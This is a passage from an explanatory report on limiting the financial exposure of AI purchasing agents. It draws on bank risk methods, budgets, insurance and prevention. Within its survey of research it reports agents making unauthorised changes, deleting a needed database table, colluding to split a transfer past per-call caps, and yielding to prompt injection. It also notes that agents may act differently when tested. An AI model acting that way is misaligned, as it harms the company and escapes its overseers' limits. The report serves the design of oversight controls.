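The charge also changes after the agent has signed. A month before delivery, the charge falls to about $23,000 if the price is still $2, because the price has less time to move. If the price has risen to $2.60 by then, the charge is nearly $30,000. The agent could therefore go over its budget without doing anything. Banks commonly exceed their limits this way. In October 2020, auditors at Credit Suisse found 824 open breaches caused by market movements, which had been open for 100 days on average, and 180 caused by new trades or changes in collateral. A company would need a rule for this, such as blocking new commitments until the total is back under the budget.

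### Exposure in the opposite direction

Potential future exposure (PFE) estimates what the other side may owe the bank. An agent's exposure budget is meant to limit what the principal may owe the other side. If V is a contract's value to the principal, a bank's method would measure max(V, 0), but the budget needs max(−V, 0).

Suppose a company's agent agrees to sell a customer 400 pounds of coffee in January at $5 a pound, and the two sides will settle only the difference between that price and the market price on the settlement day. If the market price falls, the customer owes the company the difference, which is at most $2,000 even if coffee becomes free. By the bank's method, the amount the customer owes is the company's exposure. If the market price rises, the company owes the customer the difference, which has no maximum. For example, the company would owe $4,000 if the price tripled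 to $15.

The error would be worst for contracts where the other side has already paid. When a bank sells an option and collects the whole price at the start, the Basel Committee lets it count its exposure as zero, because the buyer owes it nothing more. This applies only if the option is outside any netting or collateral agreement. The bank could still lose a great deal on the option, but other rules cover that risk. Suppose an agent sold a customer the right to buy 10,000 units at $2 each, for a fee of $1,000 paid at once. Its exposure under this rule would be zero, but if the price rose to $5, the company would have to buy the units for $50,000 and sell them to the customer for $20,000.

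The calculation is easy to reverse because the same simulated paths also show what the bank could owe. In the earlier table, the bank owes $35,000 on path 4 and nothing on the others, so it owes $7,000 on average, compared with an average exposure of $27,000. Banks already use a measure of this kind when they price derivatives. *Counterparty Risk and the Impact of Collateralization in CDS Contracts* (2011) calls it expected negative exposure and defines it for the case in which the investor itself defaults.

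The standard formula gives very different results for the two sides. The bank that owed $40,000 had an exposure of about $34,200. The same contracts are worth $40,000 to its counterparty, whose exposure is 1.4 × ($40,000 + $40,000) = $112,000. A company that used the formula without changing the sign of the contracts' value would count $34,200 against its agent's limit for contracts on which the company already owed $40,000.

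A bank also needs capital for only a fraction of its exposure, because it loses that amount only if the counterparty fails. The company has to pay for its 10,000 units even if everyone involved stays solvent, so there is no reason to reduce the charge in the same way.

The company also has to decide whether its budget should limit payments or losses. The $25,600 is a payment for 10,000 units. A bank would value contract D at about zero whatever happened to the price, because the buyer pays what the units are worth on the day. The company would lose little by ordering too many units if it could resell them immediately, but it could lose the whole payment if nobody else wanted them. Counting the payment is the cautious choice, and it also shows how much cash the company needs.

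### Which parts an agent's budget can use

Calculating exposure by date is useful even for commitments with no market price. A company could list the most it might have to pay in each future month. The subscription adds $900 every month, the order adds $25,600 in the month of delivery, and the guarantee adds $50,000 in any month when the customer could claim. The company may be able to afford the total over a year but not the payments due in a month when the delivery and a claim coincide.

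One advantage of a quantile is that the company can test it. If its agents place 100 orders for different goods at different times, about five should cost more than their 95% estimates. If 15 do, the estimates are probably too low.

The netting rules apply to agents with little change. If a supplier owes the company a $5,000 refund, the company can subtract it from what it owes that supplier, as long as the contract allows this and would hold up if the supplier went bankrupt. The company can't subtract the refund from a guarantee it gave to a customer. An agent may treat a promise from one party as cover for a debt to another, and the budget software shouldn't accept that.

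The company could adapt the margin period of risk to commitments it can stop, by estimating how much it could owe before it notices a problem and ends the arrangement. If the contractor on the retainer can bill $2,000 a day and somebody checks the invoices every ten days, up to $20,000 could build up between checks, plus whatever the contractor bills while the company is cancelling. A computing job that costs $50 an hour and starts on Friday evening could cost $3,000 before anyone looks at it on Monday morning. The company could also copy the rule about disputes by assuming a longer delay for a contractor whose bills it has contested.

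The simulation is harder to reuse. Banks can estimate volatility from years of daily prices, and the company can do the same for the order if the units are a commodity with a public market. But the chance that a contractor bills in full, or that the company's own work falls short, has no daily price. A company that has given three guarantees without a claim has learned very little, because even if one guarantee in five led to a claim, three in a row would be free of claims about half the time. The fixed percentages in the standard formula don't help either, because supervisors based them on how much market prices had moved.

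## The case for charging agents an estimated exposure

Suppose the purchasing agent orders $20,000 of laptops and $20,000 of parts made to the company's own design. If the orders turn out to be a mistake, the company can return the laptops for a $500 fee, but nobody else will buy the parts. Full counting charges $20,000 against the budget for each order. People who favour estimated charges would deduct only the loss likely to remain after the company has cancelled, returned or resold what it can, so the laptops might count as $500 and the parts as nearly $20,000. This kind of budget limits losses rather than payments, and lets the agent do more work under the same ceiling.

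The most developed version of this approach is Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's "irreversibility budget". *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) had already used that name for a simpler rule for military agents. The rule gives each tool call a score between 0 and 1 and makes the agent pause for human re-authorisation when the sum of the scores reaches a limit.

### The loss that remains after recovery

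In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, the charge for an action *e* is

c(*e*, γ) = Q_γ[L(*e*)],

where L(*e*) is the loss that remains, over a chosen period, once the company has used every available refund, cancellation and other remedy. Q_γ is a quantile, as in the banks' formula for potential future exposure, but here it applies to the principal's own loss. If a company that regrets a $10,000 order gets back at least $4,800 in 95 cases out of 100, the 95% charge is $5,200.

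The size of the charge depends mostly on what the company can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those that can be reversed exactly, those that can only be compensated for at a cost, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. If an action needs compensation, nothing done later can avoid that cost, so the company should count it before the agent acts.

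A refund button can make an action look more reversible than it is. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an exact reversal requires a complete record of the earlier state, the power to restore it without anyone else's help, and certainty that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In the paper's test of file recovery, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased edits that a colleague had made in the meantime. Similarly, a company that cancels an order for a full refund may still miss its own delivery date because the goods never came, and the charge should include that loss too.

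### Checking three budgets at once

The software keeps a ledger for each agent, for the workflow the agent belongs to, and for the organisation that owns all the agents. Before an action takes effect, it goes through four steps:

1. A pricing service works out the charge.
2. The software adds the charge to the reserved and committed amounts in each of the three ledgers, and compares each total with that ledger's budget.
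3. If any total is over budget, it refuses the action and reserves nothing.
4. Otherwise, it reserves the charge in all three ledgers and lets the agent act.

The software performs the checks and reservations as one indivisible operation, so two agents can't both use the last of a shared budget. Once the action takes effect, the software moves the charge from reserved to committed. If the agent drops the action, or the company successfully compensates for it, the software releases the charge.

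Here is an invented request for an order with a charge of $20,000:

| Ledger | Budget | Already used | Total with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Purchasing workflow | $250,000 | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Company | $1,000,000 | $985,000 | $1,005,000 |

The software refuses the order because it would put the company $5,000 over its budget, although it fits within the agent's and workflow's budgets. A person can still approve the order, in which case the software charges it to a separate allowance for exceptions. This leaves the ordinary budget unchanged and keeps the extra exposure on record.

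Khan lists several tools that already reserve a cautious estimate before calls to language models. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler add estimates for other kinds of action and one running total across many agents.

### Who sets the price

The agent never sets the charge for its own actions. An attacker who controls an agent could have it describe an irreversible bank transfer as refundable, and even an honest agent might be too optimistic about a contract it needs for its task. The software therefore identifies the action from evidence that the agent can't rewrite, such as the tool's identity and signed specification, and the address and format of the request. If the evidence fits several types of action, the software applies the highest charge among them.

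The initial charge is a cautious upper estimate of the exposure, listed in the tool's specification. The company can test this estimate against records of past actions and correct it as receipts show how much money came back.

But a price from a trusted source can still be wrong, because somebody has to write the specification. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes, ranging from tools that only read data to tools whose effects nobody can undo. One of the two researchers then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system. Of the 148 ratings in the review, only 75 matched the original class, and 67 were more cautious. Some disagreements were about who could carry out a recovery, or whether outsiders might have noticed the change. The review suggests that careful people can put the same tool in different classes and so give it very different prices, though it was not an independent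 check and doesn't show which rating was right.

### Fifty agents and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the design on the simulated fleet of fifty purchasing agents. Each run lasts 1,000 time steps. In a calm step, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase. A price alert raises this to 5% for 50 steps, so the agents make roughly 125 proposals during the alert and 24 in the rest of the run. A typical purchase costs about $15,000. The company recovers 75% of the price on average, and it can tolerate an unrecovered loss of $250,000.

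In one version, software checks only that each purchase costs no more than $50,000 and that no agent buys too often. In the other, each purchase reduces a shared $250,000 budget by 52% of its price, because the unrecovered share stays below 52% in 95% of cases.

With limits on single calls, the average loss was about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. With the budget, none of the 300 runs went over the tolerance. The average loss was about $120,000, or 0.48 times the tolerance, because the $250,000 budget allowed about $481,000 of purchases ($250,000 ÷ 0.52) and the company loses a quarter of that on average. Counting each purchase in full would have stopped the fleet at $250,000 of purchases.

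The budget's advantage over limits on single calls grows with the number of agents. With limits on single calls, the loss reached 9.7 times the tolerance with two hundred agents and 48 times the tolerance, or about $12 million, with a thousand. Under the budget, the loss stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance at every fleet size.

The budget also made it less useful to split a large payment into small ones. When colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the cap, all of it passed the limits on single calls. The budget let through $459,000 however small the pieces were, because the charge depends on the amount, not the number of payments. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000.

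A simpler alternative is a circuit breaker, which needs no estimates and halts every agent once observed losses reach the tolerance. When losses were recorded immediately, they totaled 1.03 times the tolerance, which many companies would accept. A 50-step delay in recording them raised the total to 2.2 times the tolerance, nearly as bad as having no shared control. The purchasing agent's contracts would involve much longer delays, because a customer may not claim on a guarantee until years after the agent signed it.

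These results come from a simulation with constructed prices. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose how much the company recovers from its purchases and calculated the 52% charge from the same assumption, so the charge was correct by design. They call pricing the main open problem, and in their tests losses exceeded the tolerance in many runs when prices were too low, labels were false or recoveries fell together. The main results therefore show that a shared budget works when its prices are right, but give little evidence about whether a real company could get them right.

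### The work that the budget refuses

When the budget equaled the tolerance, the fleet made all its routine purchases before the alert, but only 14% of the purchases it proposed during the alert. Some of the refused purchases would presumably have been good, since buying early made sense for each agent. After the alert, even routine purchases had to wait until the budget was renewed.

The company can change this balance by resizing the budget. Halving the budget still allowed 93% of routine purchases, while doubling it led to losses above the tolerance in a third of the runs. Better rules for sharing the budget helped more. When one workflow went out of control, restricting it to 60% of the company's budget let a neighbouring workflow complete 89% of its work instead of 48%. Letting a person approve up to 50 exceptions in each period brought work after the alert back to 93% and added $75,000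 of knowingly accepted exposure. The simulation probably overstates how much work would be refused, because it never returned budget after a refund.

The comparison most relevant to full counting used a mix of refundable and final actions. When each type was charged for its likely loss, the agents completed 1.8 times as much work by value as they did under a cap on face amounts. That ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike, so a company whose contracts are all hard to cancel would gain little from the extra effort of pricing them.

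The design needs to change before it suits long contracts, because the budget resets after each period, such as a trading day. This works for purchases whose outcome is soon known, but an agent with a daily budget could sign another three-year subscription every day. In a test with three periods, resetting the budget each period let through 72% of a campaign that spread its actions across them. For the purchasing agent, each charge would have to stay on the budget until the obligation ended, as it does under full counting.

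### Losses too rare for a quantile to count

A 95% quantile leaves out any loss that has less than a 5% chance of happening. If the customer has a 2% chance of claiming on the $50,000 guarantee, the company pays nothing in 98 cases out of 100, so the 95% charge is zero. The agent could give twenty such guarantees without using any of its budget. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one customer claims is one in three, and the 95% quantile of the total is $100,000. Adding up quantiles can therefore give a total that is far too low.

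Expected shortfall avoids this by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases. For the guarantee, those cases are the 2% in which the customer claims and another 3% in which nothing happens, so the charge is 2/5 of $50,000, or $20,000. Under a budget of $200,000, the agent could give ten guarantees, compared with four under full counting. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the quantile because companies know it and it is easy to simulate, but their ledger would also work with expected shortfall.

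*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that already charges for the worst outcomes in this way. Before each step, software generates several possible results, gives each a risk score, and takes a weighted average of the worst scores. If that average exceeds what remains of a budget shared across the whole task, the agent has to try something else, and after repeated failures the task ends. Pan and colleagues tested the system with attacks that put malicious instructions in the agent's prompt. With GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 78% when the software used an ordinary average and 81% without the shared budget. The agent did about as well on legitimate tasks in all three versions. The budget is measured in risk scores rather than dollars, and a system that lets nearly half of the attacks succeed can't serve as a firm limit,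 but the tests suggest that an ordinary average gives too little weight to the worst outcomes.

### Training an agent to keep its own costs down

Developers can also train an agent to avoid costly actions in the first place. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *Constrained* reinforcement learning adds a budget for the harm done along the way:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

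where C is the sum of the costs in one episode, such as a single task, d is the budget, and E means the average over many episodes. A common method puts a price on each unit of cost, and raises the price during training for as long as the average is over budget.

The formula limits only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a program with a cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 units in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but in one episode in ten its cost is four times the budget.

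They then measured the size of the problem for five standard methods, using simulated robots that must reach a target without entering hazards. The worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the methods also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes. One method averaged 19 units overall but 139 in its worst tenth of episodes.

Stricter training did not solve this where hazards were dense. Even robots that could see their remaining budget stopped earning much reward before their worst episodes became safe. In tasks where simulated robots had to run without breaking a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget and kept the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that training can control the worst cases only if the program can reliably find ways of doing the task that are both safe and successful. If this holds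 for purchasing, training should work better for an agent with many cancellable contracts to choose from than for one whose suppliers all insist on long terms.

Work on language models and robots has the same limitation. Keeping the cost of every possible response below a threshold is hard, so researchers usually limit the expected cost instead, according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes SafeVLA, a robot control model that had lower safety costs after training with a limit on expected cost and still did its tasks. The survey warns, however, that such a limit guarantees nothing about a single run.

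Developers also need an estimate of the exposure at signing to train agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) notes that methods for training agents under constraints usually assume the constraint is available to the learning program, and proposes training agents inside the same admission checks that will govern them later. This would matter a great deal for contracts. If a training episode ends on the day the agent signs the subscription, the agent learns that the subscription costs $900, unless the developers charge it for the remaining 35 months at signing.

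### Penalties for closing off options

Another line of research penalises an agent for reducing what remains possible afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward for each situation that became harder to reach than if the agent had done nothing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead of situations:

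penalty = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|,

where Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue some other goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Signing a long contract would score badly by this measure, because money owed to one supplier is no longer available for most other purposes.

Krakovna and colleagues also encountered the problem of later obligations, in an example where an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase has not broken yet, so a penalty based on the present situation misses the damage. To account for it, they simulated what would happen if the agent did nothing more and compared that with what would have happened without its last action. For the subscription, this comparison gives 35 further payments of $900.

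Both groups tested their ideas only in tiny grid worlds, and the penalty was hard to compute or to set at the right level for anything larger. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on this work with a method for language models. Several weaker models or simple checks score each action the agent proposes, and the penalty grows as their scores move away from the ones they give a safe default, such as doing nothing. The software increases the penalty's weight after each bad outcome and reduces it slightly after each good one. The long-run rate of bad outcomes settles at or below a target that the user chooses, and in tests on programming tasks and text-based games it came close to the target. The method requires outcomes to be known soon enough to adjust the penalty. It also requires a maximum loss, which the order for 10,000 units doesn't have.

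A penalty discourages an action but does not set a limit. Krakovna and colleagues intended this, so that an agent asked to make an omelette would still break the eggs. But an agent that expects a large enough reward will accept the penalty and sign the contract, however much the company already owes.

More recent work trains agents to recognise risky steps. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a separate controller that tells an agent when to act and when to ask the user, with a penalty for unauthorised irreversible actions. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small language models on tools labelled by their effects, so that a model would ask before deleting data or spending money. The models learned to do this with the tools in their training, but did so much less often with unfamiliar ones.

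Larger models also overstep. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on office tasks with instructions to ask if a request was ambiguous. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Training can reduce how often an agent proposes a bad commitment, but a company that needs a firm limit still has to check the total outside the agent.

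### The four contracts at their estimated charges

The bank methods have already given a figure for each of the purchasing agent's contracts. After the first subscription payment, they come to:

| | Full amount | Estimated charge |
|---|---|---|
| A: subscription | $31,500 | $31,500 |
| B: retainer | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| C: guarantee | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| D: order for 10,000 units | $30,000, with a price cap | $25,600, without one |
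| Total | $151,500 | $86,100 |

The first three charges add up to $60,500, and the order brings the total to $86,100. With a $100,000 budget, the agent can sign all four contracts and still have $13,900 left, while full counting would have stopped it after the retainer.

In return, the owner accepts that the company may owe more than the budget. If the contractor bills in full, the customer claims in full and the units cost exactly what the agent was charged for them, the company owes $147,100. If the unit price rises to $5, it owes $171,500. The company needs cash, credit or insurance to cover whatever it owes above the budget.

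The owner also has a clear probability only for the charge for the order, not for the total, so nobody can say how likely the company is to owe more than $86,100.

The company could replace the bank percentages with its own estimates. It might charge $20,000 for the retainer, which is what the contractor could bill between two checks of the invoices. It might also charge $20,000 for the guarantee, which is its expected shortfall if the chance of a claim is 2%. The total is $97,100, and all four contracts still fit. If the chance of a claim is actually 4%, the charge for the guarantee doubles to $40,000 and the total is $117,100, so the agent would have to give up at least one contract. A company that has given only a few guarantees can't tell whether the chance of a claim is 2% or 4%, so its owner would be relying on a guess.

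## The case for reserves and insurance, and the case for removing abilities

With estimated charges, the purchasing agent could sign contracts that cost its company $147,100 under a budget of $100,000. Some researchers think this is acceptable as long as money is available to pay the claims, as it is in construction or online retail. Others argue that money repairs only some kinds of harm, so a company should remove an agent's ability to cause the rest.

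The money can come from several places. A company can keep a reserve of its own cash. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. The party doing the work can also post collateral or arrange a performance bond. With insurance, a company pays a premium, and the insurer pays if a specified loss occurs.

Insurance can be much cheaper than a reserve because insurers pool risks. A company that has given one $50,000 guarantee, with a 2% chance of a claim, needs $50,000 to be sure of paying, although the expected cost is $1,000. An insurer that covers 1,000 such guarantees for unrelated companies expects 20 claims and has less than a 1% chance of facing more than 31. With $1.55 million, or $1,550 per guarantee, it can be 99% sure of paying everyone. This works only if the claims are unrelated and the insurer knows that the chance of each is 2%.

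### A deposit and a premium for each job

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying and insuring agents that work for other people. For a job such as making slides, where the customer can lose only the fee, the standard uses escrow. If an agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check its work, the standard adds an underwriter, who takes on the risk of a loss for a premium.

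In their example, a man called Andy has his assistant program hire another agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee:

1. The fee goes into escrow.
2. An underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and asks the agent's provider for $1 of collateral.
3. Andy pays the premium and the provider posts the collateral. The system releases the $10 once the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter have approved.
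4. An evaluator compares the bank's receipt with the signed agreement. If the job succeeded, the provider gets the fee and its collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, the provider can lose its collateral, and the underwriter pays Andy up to the policy's limit.

If the provider refuses to post collateral, the job goes ahead only if Andy accepts the whole risk himself.

The standard leaves pricing to the underwriter. To test it, Hua and colleagues used a simple rule:

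collateral = σ × M,

premium = p × (1 − σ) × M × (1 + λ),

where M is the money at risk, p is the estimated chance of failure, and λ is the underwriter's margin. The share that the provider must post, σ, rises with p along an S-shaped curve. For a $1,000 job with a 15% chance of failure, one of the curves they tested gives collateral of $378 and a premium of $93 before the margin.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs that failed 15% of the time on average. When the premium equalled the expected loss, 45% of users bought cover and users' losses fell by 61%, not counting the premiums, but the underwriter ended $1,412 short. When the premium was twice the expected loss, only 13% bought cover and losses fell by 24%. An underwriter that failed to recognise any risk charged nothing, attracted 82% of users and lost $67,483. They chose the failure rates and the users' behaviour themselves, so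 the results illustrate the trade-offs but don't show what cover would cost. They say the bottleneck is estimating the risk.

The standard suits a company that hires an agent from another firm, because that firm can post collateral against the agent's mistakes. A company that runs its own purchasing agent would be posting collateral to itself. The standard also doesn't help with a contract the company wanted. If somebody asked for the 36-month subscription, the agent did its job and the company owes the money.

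### A reserve for each action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, applies an insurer's methods inside the software that runs the agent. A companion paper on the mathematics, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), gives the basic rule: every action with side effects pays a toll, or the software blocks it, replaces it with a safer action or passes it to a person. Chen's version has three stages:

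1. *Quote.* The software identifies the proposed action and sets a cautious reserve for the loss it could cause, compared with a fixed safe alternative.
2. *Bind.* If the reserve fits the remaining budget, the software deducts it and issues a token for that exact action. If it doesn't fit, the agent gets the safe alternative, such as a draft for a person to approve.
3. *Commit.* The token works only if nothing relevant has changed since the quote.

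This resembles the budgets of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, but Chen adds a guarantee about total losses. The company picks an overall chance of failure, such as 5%, and divides it among the actions. If each reserve's chance of being too small is no greater than its share, total losses have at least a 95% chance of staying within total reserves, even if the losses tend to happen together.

The purchasing agent's owner lacked this kind of probability, but getting it requires large reserves. If the company divides a 5% chance of a shortfall equally among the four contracts, each reserve can have at most a 1.25% chance of being too small. The order for 10,000 units then needs about $27,900. The guarantee needs the full $50,000, because its 2% chance of a claim is more than 1.25%. The retainer needs $40,000 unless the company has good evidence that contractors rarely bill that much. With $31,500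 for the subscription, the total is $149,400, almost as much as under full counting. If the company instead allotted 2 of its 5 percentage points to the guarantee, the guarantee would need no reserve, just as its 95% charge was zero.

Chen tested the method on a refund simulator with five cases, 60 published runs of a customer-service agent for shops and airlines, and 360 recorded runs of three language models working on databases. The budget needed to allow half of the agents' proposed actions, weighted by seriousness, was 22 times higher for databases than for refunds. Chen has not yet checked on separate data whether each reserve is large enough as often as the guarantee requires.

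A live test with a real database showed how much the budget's size matters. One of its two tasks involved a table that looked unused but that other work depended on. With a budget of 500 units, the software prevented every loss in 30 runs across both tasks. Deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,400 units, so a budget of 6,500 allowed it. With that budget, two of the three models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. The small budget had protected the table only because it was below the required reserve, and a larger reserve covers the damage without restoring the table.

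Chen also found a gap in an early version of the rules. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, but ten $50 coupons needed none, because each was below a threshold for small payments. The fix was to add up all payments to the same customer before setting the reserve, much as an exposure budget does.

### A price for each run

An insurer could also look at what an agent does on a particular job. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this using the agent's *trace*, the log of its tool calls and messages. The paper scores each action for how irreversible it is, how much it can reach, how uncertain its outcome is, how late in the run it comes, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so an action that only reads data scores zero. Fixed rules then combine the scores with the customer's assets and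 the policy's terms to give an expected claim.

An insurance policy's terms can leave the customer with much of the loss. Suppose an agent causes $80,000 of damage under a policy with a $10,000 deductible, a $50,000 limit and a 10% share for the customer. The insurer pays 90% of $50,000, or $45,000, and the customer bears the other $35,000.

No records of settled insurance claims for AI agents exist yet, so Xu and colleagues used 25,000 simulated runs, 1,000 real traces from coding agents, a database of 10,037 security incidents and, for a sense of scale, 31 public cases. In the simulated runs, charging everyone the same price gave an average error of $17,700 per run, and pricing by trace reduced it to $569. But the losses came from the team's own rules, so this doesn't show that the prices would match real claims. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the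 rules but not the dollar amounts.

Accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses. On the coding traces, the average loss in the worst 5% of runs fell only when the software used the scores to decide when to step in before an action. This cut the loss by 72% and required reviewing about one run in five. Premiums that ignored the worst outcomes covered the insurer's claims and costs less than 5% of the time. Charging heavily for those outcomes raised this to 80%, but fewer customers bought insurance.

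The method applies only to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, because an insurer needs comparable past runs to set a price. A purchasing agent that may buy only office equipment from approved suppliers could qualify, while an agent with a company credit card and instructions to "grow the business" could not.

### What insurers sell now

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements up to mid-2026. The market for AI-specific cover is small. Munich Re has insured against models becoming less accurate over time since 2018. Armilla, which launched a product with Lloyd's backing in April 2025, emphasises false statements by AI and wider AI liability. Other insurers concentrate on intellectual property, autonomous vehicles or deepfake fraud.

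Some insurers are instead adding AI exclusions to their ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, has published an exclusion for claims arising from generative AI. Many older policies neither include nor exclude such losses, so a claim may depend on, for example, whether tricking a chatbot with hidden instructions counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. Leung and colleagues stress that they measured what insurers say they cover, and that actual policies might pay less.

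According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), most of the risk from AI agents falls under these older policies, and nobody has priced it. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses reported mature controls for autonomous agents. More than 90% of business leaders said they wanted insurance designed for advanced AI.

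None of the main insurance products is aimed at an agent that signs a valid but unwise contract, although broad wording such as "AI Agent Failure" might cover some cases. Insurers traditionally want a loss to be accidental, possible to estimate, independent of other losses and limited in size. They also want an affordable premium and a customer who can't cause the loss on purpose. The subscription isn't an accidental loss, because the company is certain to owe the payments.

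### What carries over from bank risk management

Nagaraj and Lee argue that for some harms no reserve is large enough. They begin with their formula for expected harm, which multiplies probability, severity and reach. The probability of a harmful action grows with the number of steps an agent takes between human checks:

probability = 1 − (1 − h)^T,

where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps. With a 0.4% chance per step, the probability is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. Severity depends on how much of the damage the company can repair:

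severity = size of the damage × (1 − chance of detecting it in time × chance of repairing it once detected).

Suppose a mistake costs $50 per customer account, and the company detects 90% of mistakes in time and can repair 80% of those. The remaining severity is $50 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = $14 per account. If the agent takes 12 steps and can reach 1,000 accounts, the expected harm is 0.047 × $14 × 1,000, or about $660. Multiplying the averages understates the harm if one attack makes all three factors worse at once.

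Nagaraj and Lee then go through the methods of bank risk management and judge which would work for agents. These are the main ones:

| Bank practice | Equivalent for agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| List of all models in use | List of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes |
| Separate teams to build, check and audit | The same | Yes |
| Independent challenge of each model | Testers who attack the agent | Partly, because real attackers adapt |
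| Continuous monitoring | Monitoring of agents and of updates to their models | Partly, because an agent may behave differently when tested |
| Probability of default | Probability of a harmful action | Partly, because harmful actions are rare and past rates are unreliable |
| Share of a loan recovered | Share of damage detected and repaired | Partly, because attackers interfere with detection |
| Spreading risk over many borrowers | Spreading work over many agents | No, if the agents share a model |
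| Capital | Limits on what agents can do | No |

They give three reasons for the last row. The first is that losses must be measured in a common unit before capital can be held against them. A bank can add up its losses in dollars and hold dollars against the total, but there is no defensible way to convert a leaked customer record or a breach of regulations into dollars.

Capital is also interchangeable, since a dollar can cover a loss on any loan. An agent's protections, such as human review, backups and narrow permissions, are not, so extra reviewers can't make up for a missing backup. Each addition to a protection also helps less than the one before. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the first unit of review capacity lowered the 99th percentile of losses by about $4,100, and a unit added near the maximum lowered it by about $600.

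A capital reserve works because a later payment can make up for a financial loss. But it can't undo the harm if an agent has sent a database to a stranger or destroyed a system that has no backup.

### A limit that detection and rollback cannot meet

Nagaraj and Lee turn the third reason into a theorem. Suppose a company wants its average loss in the worst 1% of customer sessions to stay below a limit. If it relies on review and rollback, then however much it spends on them,

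average loss in the worst 1% ≥ θ × min{1, p ÷ 0.01},

where θ is the smallest possible irreversible loss and p is the chance of one in a session, under the worst attack the company considers. In their example θ is $50,000 and p is just under 0.6%. The worst 1% of sessions then includes an irreversible loss nearly six times out of ten, so the average is at least $29,700. The company's limit is $2,500. The simulated average was higher still, at about $148,000, because most of the irreversible losses were well above $50,000.

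Only *prevention*, which makes the action impossible for the agent, can bring the figure below the limit. It works by withholding a permission or by sending such actions through a separate process that no agent controls. In the example, the cheapest set of protections blocked 99% of the irreversible actions, even though prevention had by far the highest unit cost.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers can't stop an irreversible action and that rollback can't reduce its cost. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks such actions with probability q, the minimum is multiplied by 1 − q. In the example, blocking a little over 98% of these actions would bring the irreversible losses under $2,500. Requiring a person to approve each payment before it goes out is a review of this kind, so the theorem applies mainly to controls that act too late to stop the action.

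They also make an argument that doesn't depend on the assumption. In another simulation, where reviewers stopped 90% of the harmful actions they looked at, the chance of an irreversible loss never fell below about 0.066% per session. At that rate, a company with a million sessions a year would have about 660 such losses. As with all their figures, the inputs are illustrative, so a real company's number could be far higher or lower.

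### What compensation can repair

A supporter of insurance can point out that the irreversible action in Nagaraj and Lee's example is a bank transfer, typically of about $80,000. Nobody can reverse the transfer, but an insurer can reimburse the company. Banks likewise hold capital to cover loans that bankrupt borrowers may never repay. A reserve works when money can make up for the harm, as it can for most of what a purchasing agent does. Nagaraj and Lee's model includes review, rollback and prevention but no insurance, so the theorem doesn't show that an insured company would exceed its limit after the insurer had paid. Removing every irreversible action would also stop the agent from placing most firm orders, which is much of its job.

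Insurance works well for payments but poorly for harm to other people. If an agent sends medical records to a stranger, a policy may pay the company's costs, but the patients have still lost their privacy. Hua and colleagues concede that privacy harm, defamation and psychological harm have no agreed price. Chen puts actions that bind outsiders in the most serious class, arguing that reversing them unilaterally "cannot be priced at any budget", although agents in the airline tests could still make bookings once the budget was large enough. Xu and colleagues found that only intervening beforehand reduced the worst losses. An insured company therefore still has to prevent some actions.

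### Four contracts and a set of customer files

A company can use different approaches for different things its agent does. Suppose the purchasing agent also makes a fifth commitment, E, by giving a supplier's account access to files on 10,000 customers.

| | Can money settle it? | What money can do in advance | Which ability to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: subscription | Yes | Set aside the remaining $31,500 | None, if the company can afford it |
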